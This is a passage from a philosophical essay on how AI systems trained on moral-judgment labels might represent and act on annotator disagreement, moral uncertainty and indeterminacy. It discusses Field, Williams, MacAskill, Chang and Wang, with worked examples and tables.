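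The opposite failure can occur when annotators have only two options. Suppose they all regard Ann's old permission as a borderline case but lean very slightly towards "not wrong" because her partner never withdrew it. They may then all mark "not wrong" every time they are asked. A labelling convention, such as choosing "not wrong" whenever there is doubt, could have the same effect.

Some conventions, such as keeping one side of an escalator clear, do change the moral facts. If couples generally came to expect emergency permissions to end with the emergency, Ann's partner might determinately not have consented. But a rule for filling in forms doesn't change whether Ann's partner consented.

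If epistemicism is true, the bottom row of the table is empty, and even splits can only ever come from determinate questions.

### When the arguments run out

Suppose a case passes every test: the annotators have all the facts, they are individually torn rather than divided into camps, many of them choose "no definite answer", and nobody can produce a convincing argument either way. Ruling out the other explanations does not by itself show that the question has no answer.

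The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against this step in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He thought that if we find no good argument that an act is wrong and no good argument that it is permissible, we should by default be uncertain. The claim that there is no right answer is a further claim about morality, as ambitious as the other two, and it needs its own argument. Chang makes a related complaint when she calls indeterminacy a "dumping ground" for difficult cases and says that philosophers arrive at it mainly by eliminating the alternatives they have thought of.

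Gamester's account suggests a reply. If no reasonable person could ever reach a stable verdict, however much they improved their outlook, then insisting on a hidden answer is a strange kind of scepticism that seems to have nothing to recommend it. The failure of inquiry would itself be a reason to believe in indeterminacy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral answers can't lie permanently beyond our reach, though a realist may not accept that. It also requires much more than a run of unsuccessful arguments. We would need a reason to think no future argument could succeed, and it is hard to see how a set of labels could provide one.

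A better reply is that in some cases we have a positive argument for indeterminacy. With Ann's old permission, we can point to clear cases of consent, clear cases of its absence, a gradual series between them, and several ways of making "consent" precise that fit everything people have agreed about the word. This will not persuade an epistemicist, but it is an argument about consent, not just about the failure of other arguments. We have no comparable argument for the conflict between privacy and suspicion, so the annotators' disagreement there, however lasting, gives us reason only to be uncertain.

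## Recording the result and acting on it

Once developers have worked out as well as they can why people disagree about Ann, their system has to report the result to its users. An ordinary classifier can only give probabilities, and its probabilities for "wrong" and "not wrong" must sum to 1, so it can lower its confidence in one answer only by raising its confidence in the other. The same is true of every model in a collection and of their average. Neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty can therefore represent low confidence in both answers, which some philosophers think is the right attitude to an indeterminate question.

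### Low confidence in both answers

The philosopher Hartry Field holds this view. Suppose you are sure that the permission Ann's partner gave her nearly six years ago is a borderline case of consent. On Field's account, your confidence that she did wrong and your confidence that she did not can both be close to 0. If you are only 80% sure that the case is indeterminate, and have no idea which answer is right if it is determinate, your confidence in each answer might be 0.1. Williams notes that Field uses this low confidence in both answers to explain how indeterminacy differs from the hidden answers that epistemicists believe in.

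The right numbers depend on what indeterminacy is. Williams compares several theories of it, and the table applies them to someone who knows all the facts about Ann's old permission.

| Theory of the borderline case | Confidence in "wrong" | Confidence in "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is true, but nobody can know which | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither answer is true | 0 | 0 |
| Both answers are true | 1 | 1 |
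| Each answer is half true | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary classifier can't output the figures in the two middle rows. It can output 0.5 and 0.5, but those figures fit both the first row and the last. Only the first row describes doubt, because the last describes someone who is sure that each answer is half true.

Dorr uses the glass example to show why ignorance and indeterminacy call for different replies. Suppose you can see that the glass is between 60% and 70% full, and someone who can't see it asks whether it is at least 65% full. "I don't know" is the right reply. If they ask whether it is pretty full, the same reply would mislead them, because they would think you couldn't see the glass properly. It would be better to call it a borderline case, or just say it is about two-thirds full. Similarly, a system that answers "I don't know" about Ann's old permission may send her looking for a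 fact that does not exist.

Dorr's theory that borderline cases involve no ignorance has an awkward consequence, though. Almost everyone who writes about vagueness assumes that nobody can know the answer to an indeterminate question, so you don't know that the glass is pretty full. If it were pretty full, you would be ignorant of that. But according to the theory you aren't ignorant of anything relevant, so the glass is not pretty full. The same argument, starting from the fact that you don't know that the glass is not pretty full, shows that it is. To keep the theory, one has to give up either the assumption about knowledge or some fairly basic logic. The advice about wording seems right even if the theory is wrong, since an epistemicist could also want to avoid "I don't know" if it leads people to search for an answer they could never find.

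Developers could get close to Field's numbers by adding a third label, "no definite answer", so that a model could assign 0.8 to it and 0.1 to each of the other two. But if they train the model on votes, the 0.8 will be its estimate of the share of people who choose that label, and those people could be mistaken.

### Sets of probabilities and belief functions

The model could also output a range. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) add several small networks to a shared language model and report the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. The five networks in the earlier example would produce the range 0.3 to 0.7. This range supports a confidence of at least 0.3 in "wrong" and at least 0.3 in "not wrong", and leaves the other 0.4 assigned to neither.

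The result looks like the attitude Field describes, but Mukherjee and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign that the model has more to learn. If more votes led the networks to agree on 0.5, the range would shrink to almost nothing, whether or not the question had an answer.

Philosophers use the same mathematics for indeterminacy. Williams describes a view on which it can be indeterminate what a person believes. Someone with this attitude to Ann's old permission would be certain that she did wrong on some sharpenings of "consent" and certain that she did not on others, so their lowest probability would be 0 and their highest 1. A model that had seen no relevant data could have the same range, so a user who saw only the two ranges could not tell which came from the model and which from the person, who knows every fact about the case.

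Belief functions raise the same problem. They divide one unit of belief among "wrong", "not wrong" and "one or the other", and the last share is uncommitted. Subjective logic, which Vasilakes and colleagues used to encode annotators' labels, is one version. In its standard form, someone who has seen *k* votes for "wrong" out of *n* gives *k*/(*n* + 2) to "wrong" and (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + 2) to "not wrong", and leaves 2/(*n* + 2) uncommitted.

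| Votes, split evenly | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 998 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

The uncommitted share depends only on the number of votes, and it disappears as votes accumulate even if people keep disagreeing. A share that represented indeterminacy would have to stay large no matter how many people voted. A developer could define a belief function with such a share, but a reader couldn't tell from the figure 0.2 alone which definition was used.

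Mukherjee and colleagues address part of the problem by adding a separate output trained to predict disagreement between annotators. With one of the smaller language models they tested, this output had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human uncertainty about restaurant reviews, compared with 0.36 for the best existing method. The improvement was smaller for toxic comments (0.41 against 0.27) and emotions (0.18 against 0.12). But for the restaurant reviews, they measured human uncertainty by how often annotators marked a topic "unknown", and annotators may well have done so when a review did not mention the service. If so, the model was detecting missing facts. Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that their two scores cannot collapse into one because different parts of the network produce them, but separate outputs can still be correlated.

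### What "0.5" stands for

All of these methods still require a written explanation of what the number means. A system could output 0.5 for "Ann did wrong" in at least four situations, and each needs a different report.

| What 0.5 stands for | Situation | Possible report |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about people's views | The model has seen very few votes on similar cases | "There are too few answers to tell how people would judge this." |
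| A share of people | 10,000 people have voted and split evenly | "Half of the people surveyed called this wrong." |
| Doubt about the verdict | Ann had good reason to suspect an affair | "It is unclear whether the suspicion outweighs his privacy. Better arguments might settle it." |
| An unsettled question | Ann had only the old permission | "He gave permission six years ago and never withdrew it. This is a borderline case of consent." |

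The survey report should also state who answered, what they were asked and what they knew about Ann, because each can change the share.

A system can produce the reports in the top two rows from votes alone. For the other two, someone has to supply a moral argument, which the system should make available so that users can disagree with it. Epistemicists think even borderline cases have an answer, so the first sentence of the last report is probably its most useful part, because it gives the facts and lets people draw their own conclusions.

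### Acting under moral ignorance

Suppose that Ann suspects an affair but has not yet read the messages, and that she doesn't know whether her suspicion would justify reading them. For choices like this, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the greatest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Expected choiceworthiness is its average over the moral theories one considers possible, weighted by one's confidence in each:

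$$EC(A)=\sum_i p(T_i)\,CW_i(A).$$

Here *p*(*T<sub>i</sub>*) is the confidence in theory *i*, and *CW<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* according to that theory.

MacAskill and colleagues object to the simpler rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right, because it ignores how much is at stake. If you are 51% sure that an act is slightly better than doing nothing and 49% sure that it is gravely wrong, the act is probably right, but doing it would be reckless.

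MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to basic moral claims even though basic moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, but if you have not worked out the thousandth digit of π, it is reasonable to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Williams disagrees with the whole approach, holding that doubt about the facts affects what a person ought to do but doubt about what is morally valuable does not. On this view, Ann should consider how likely the affair is, but not how likely it is that an affair would justify reading the messages. MacAskill and colleagues have a good answer to such views. Someone may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person,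 and it would be odd if they had to find out before deciding what to eat. A classifier's probability rarely separates the two sorts of doubt either.

The approach also assigns a value to moral inquiry. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that it is right for Ann to read the messages. Reading them has a value of +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and not reading them has a value of 0.

1. If she acts now, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. This is better than 0, so without further inquiry she should read them.
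2. If she could learn the answer first, she would read them only if that was right. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
3. Learning the answer is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4, and she should accept any cost below that.

Real inquiry is fallible, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. Suppose Ann asks an adviser who is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is correct. If she follows the advice, the expected value is 0.6*r* × 10 − 0.4(1 − *r*) × 10, which simplifies to 10*r* − 4.

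| Reliability of the advice | Expected value after following it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |

Advice from a single annotator who is right only 60% of the time is worthless to Ann. If the annotator advised against reading the messages, the odds would go back to even, and she would have no reason to prefer either option. MacAskill and colleagues point out more generally that, leaving aside benefits such as peace of mind, new information is worth getting only if it might change what one does. But advice from a large group of independent annotators, each with the same 60% accuracy, could be worth almost 4.

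Resolving moral uncertainty can be worth a lot of money. MacAskill and colleagues return to the foundation head who was 99% sure that moving hens out of cages has no moral value. Her $10 million would buy 100,000 years of healthy human life if spent on preventing malaria. If the hens do matter, spending it on them would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy years. At a probability of 1%, that is an expected 38,000 years, so she should choose malaria. But learning the truth would have a 1% chance of gaining her another 3.7 million years, an expected gain of 37,000. She should therefore pay up to $3.7 million to find out. The figures are partly invented and perfect moral information isn't available, but the example suggests that organisations with a lot at stake may spend too little on investigating moral questions.

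### Acting when the question has no answer

If it is indeterminate whether Ann may read the messages, there is no answer for her to find, so she cannot gain the 4 units from learning it. Epistemicists would say that there is an answer and that knowing it would be worth 4 units, but they also think nobody could find it, so in practice no inquiry could give her that value.

Developers will often be unsure whether a question has an answer. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that in an indeterminate case acting and not acting are both worth 0. Acting now is worth 2*q* and acting after a perfect inquiry is worth 6*q*, so the inquiry adds 4*q*. If it uses resources worth 1 unit, it is worthwhile as long as *q* is above a quarter. So when an inquiry would use few resources, developers should be reluctant to give up on a question merely because it may be indeterminate.

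Someone who has given up on finding an answer may still have to act. Epistemicists can treat this as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, but on Williams's view they must decide whether the uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose one option is worth 1 if a borderline claim is true and 0 if it is false, with even odds, while another is certain to be worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual, the first option has an expected value of 0.5 and one should choose the second. If it is moral, the odds do not affect the calculation. The first option is worth either 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim is true, and nobody can know whether to choose it. Williams leans towards calling the uncertainty factual but knows of no compelling argument for either view.

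For people who reject epistemicism, Williams develops a theory of "mind making". In the example of the party election, you may decide either way whether your ambiguous words to Mary were a promise, because an option is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible. But when you pick a candidate, you must also judge whether the words were a promise and resolve to treat similar words the same way in future. If you switch between the two judgments, your choices taken together can leave you definitely worse off.

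Williams defends this freedom by arguing that nobody neutral could blame you for using it. Anyone who criticises you for voting for Mary has to assume that you made no promise, and so takes a side on the question that has no answer. The theory also explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. After deciding that you promised, you believe you were right to vote for Mary, but you could just as easily have decided the opposite. You therefore think you reached the right result by an unreliable method, as a bad coffee machine sometimes makes good coffee.

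The theory is less convincing when one option is clearly fine. Suppose you have promised to bring someone a blue object and can choose between a spoon that is definitely blue and a fork that is somewhere between blue and green. You should obviously bring the spoon. Williams says that bringing the fork is also permissible, but that a moral person would bring the spoon because it is the only reliable way to do the right thing. This seems too lenient, since if you brought the fork, the person you promised could reasonably complain about what you did and not just about your character.

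A theory of degrees of truth handles this example better. Under it, you should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon. But the degrees depend on how one counts the sharpenings, and in Ann's case nothing determined the right way to count them. Williams also warns that a similar rule is known to fail under ordinary uncertainty, where the option most likely to be permissible may risk disaster.

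Ann's equivalent of the blue spoon is to ask her partner whether she may still read his messages. A system can suggest this without deciding what counts as consent. If no option is clearly permissible, a system that followed Williams's theory would need to adopt a rule, perhaps that permission lasts until someone withdraws it, and apply it to every couple. A chatbot that generates a new verdict each time would break this requirement by giving opposite advice to people in identical situations.

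### Commitment and coin flips

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes a different response to what Chang calls hard choices, which are choices between options that are on a par. The relation between such options never makes it permissible to flip a coin, although an outside reason, such as a shortage of time, might. Under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, by contrast, Chang thinks the relation between the options always permits an arbitrary choice.

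The claim about uncertainty is too strong. When reading the messages was worth 2 and leaving them alone was worth 0, flipping a coin would have been worth only 1 on average. Chang compares uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes, but people often know something about what is in each box.

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, says that instead of flipping a coin, people should either commit to an option or "drift". They commit by putting themselves behind some feature of the option, which on Chang's view can give it value it did not have before and so make it the best one for them. They drift when they choose an option for its good points without standing behind them.

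Chang applies this to hiring software. Suppose the software finds Arun, who is very productive, on a par with Bing, who is more creative and better in a team. It marks the choice as hard and passes it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the software gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun first, and uses the new weight for later applicants. If the committee drifts towards Arun, the software records the choice but still treats the two as on a par.

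The committee must actually commit, because on Chang's view the value comes from the act of committing. Even a perfect prediction of what it would choose is not enough. If Chang is right, a model trained on moral judgments could not resolve a hard choice by predicting what most annotators would say.

The proposal is most persuasive for choices about one's own life, such as whom to marry. It is harder to see why a committee's commitment should matter to Bing, who loses the job because the committee decided to care more about productivity. Bing, or a patient who needs a kidney, might reasonably prefer a coin flip.

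*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) raises other objections. A coin flip seems appropriate when someone can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and probably dangerous. People have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI systems must recognise them.

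### Can AI agents identify hard choices?

Chang's proposal also requires software that can tell when a choice is hard. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot do this, and calls this inability the identification problem. Wang calls the options in a hard choice incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Wang leaves open whether incommensurability is a form of vagueness.

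Many systems that pursue several goals give each goal a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, both cities score 6.5. If Lisbon's price score rises to 8.1, its total becomes 6.55 and the system prefers it. Under this method, either one option scores higher or the two are exactly equal, so the system cannot represent incommensurability.

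Other systems use Pareto optimisation, which removes an option only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on one. This would keep both cities, but it would also keep both options in many pairs where one is obviously better. For example, eating a slice of cake can stay on the list alongside saving a thousand lives, because it scores higher on taste.

Entropy doesn't show why a system gives two options equal probability. The system may lack information, or the options may be equally good or incommensurable, but the entropy is 1 bit in each case.

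Records of what people chose have the same weakness. Someone who went to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after thinking hard. In principle, people could label choices as incommensurable, but Wang doubts that most could reliably tell this from being unsure or indifferent.

Language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are predicting text, not weighing goals of their own, and that no study has shown they can distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. The point about goals is less convincing for an agent that can book the flight itself, although Wang applies it to those agents too. A user who only wants a warning that a choice is hard may not care whether the model has goals.

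Wang also suggests solving this by giving an agent several sets of weights, each representing an acceptable way to balance the goals. In the holiday example, one set might put 40% of the weight on price and another 60%. The agent prefers an option if every set favours it, and the choice is hard if the sets disagree.

| Option | Score with 40% on price | Score with 60% on price |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6.80 | 6.20 |
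| Lisbon | 6.20 | 6.80 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 6.24 | 6.86 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 7.00 | 8.00 |

The two sets of weights rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, and they still do if Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper, which shows that the cities are not tied. The rankings match only if Lisbon becomes much cheaper. Wang has not tested the idea in a working system, and someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable.

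The solution creates a problem for the entropy formula. If the two sets of weights choose opposite cities with complete certainty, the formula will class the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, just as it did when two models confidently disagreed about Ann. But Wang's proposal assumes that no single set is correct, so no amount of data could show which to use. A developer who included several sets because the correct weights were unknown would get the same bit, and in that case the uncertainty would be ignorance. Only a record of why the developer included the sets can distinguish the two cases.

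Even an agent that could identify hard choices would have trouble resolving them the way people do. Wang argues that people can reconsider their goals until they prefer one option, while existing AI agents change their goals only within limits humans have designed. Giving agents more freedom to change their goals could make them pursue goals nobody wants. The alternatives are to ask a person or to choose at random.

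### Matching the response to the cause

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a way to act on the two parts of a model's uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric. If both are low, the model should decide. If only the epistemic part is high, more data should be collected, and if only the aleatoric part is high, a person should review the case. If both are high, the model should give no answer.

This is a sensible start, but a high aleatoric score can have several causes, and human review doesn't suit all of them. A reviewer can supply a missing fact by asking Ann whether she had permission. But if people with the same facts permanently disagree, the reviewer only adds one more opinion, and the outcome will depend on who is on duty.

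Developers therefore need to look for the cause before choosing a response. The table lists the main possible causes, starting with the easiest to check.

| Reading of the uncertainty | Cheapest check | Fitting response | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Collect another hundred votes on the item and see whether the estimated share becomes more precise | Collect more labels | If developers take it for indeterminacy, the system may call a question unsettled when nearly everyone agrees |
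| Missing fact | Tell annotators at random that Ann did or did not have permission, and compare the votes | Ask the user for the fact, or give a separate answer for each possibility | If developers take it for a clash of values, users get no answer although one question would have provided it |
| Fluctuation | Ask the same people again on another day, with some easy items mixed in | Discard careless answers, give people more time, and report that they are torn if they still waver | If developers take it for stable disagreement, they will report two opposed camps that do not exist |
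| Stable disagreement | State the facts, then check whether each person keeps giving the same answer | Report the shares and the reasons on each side, and keep looking for better arguments | If developers take it for indeterminacy, the system could tell a country divided over slavery that there is no fact about whether slavery is wrong |
| Indeterminacy | Look for clear cases on both sides, a gradual series between them and several acceptable ways to make the key word exact; votes alone cannot show it | Describe the case as borderline, suggest an option that is clearly permissible, or apply one rule consistently | If developers take it for ignorance, they will pay for research that cannot find an answer |
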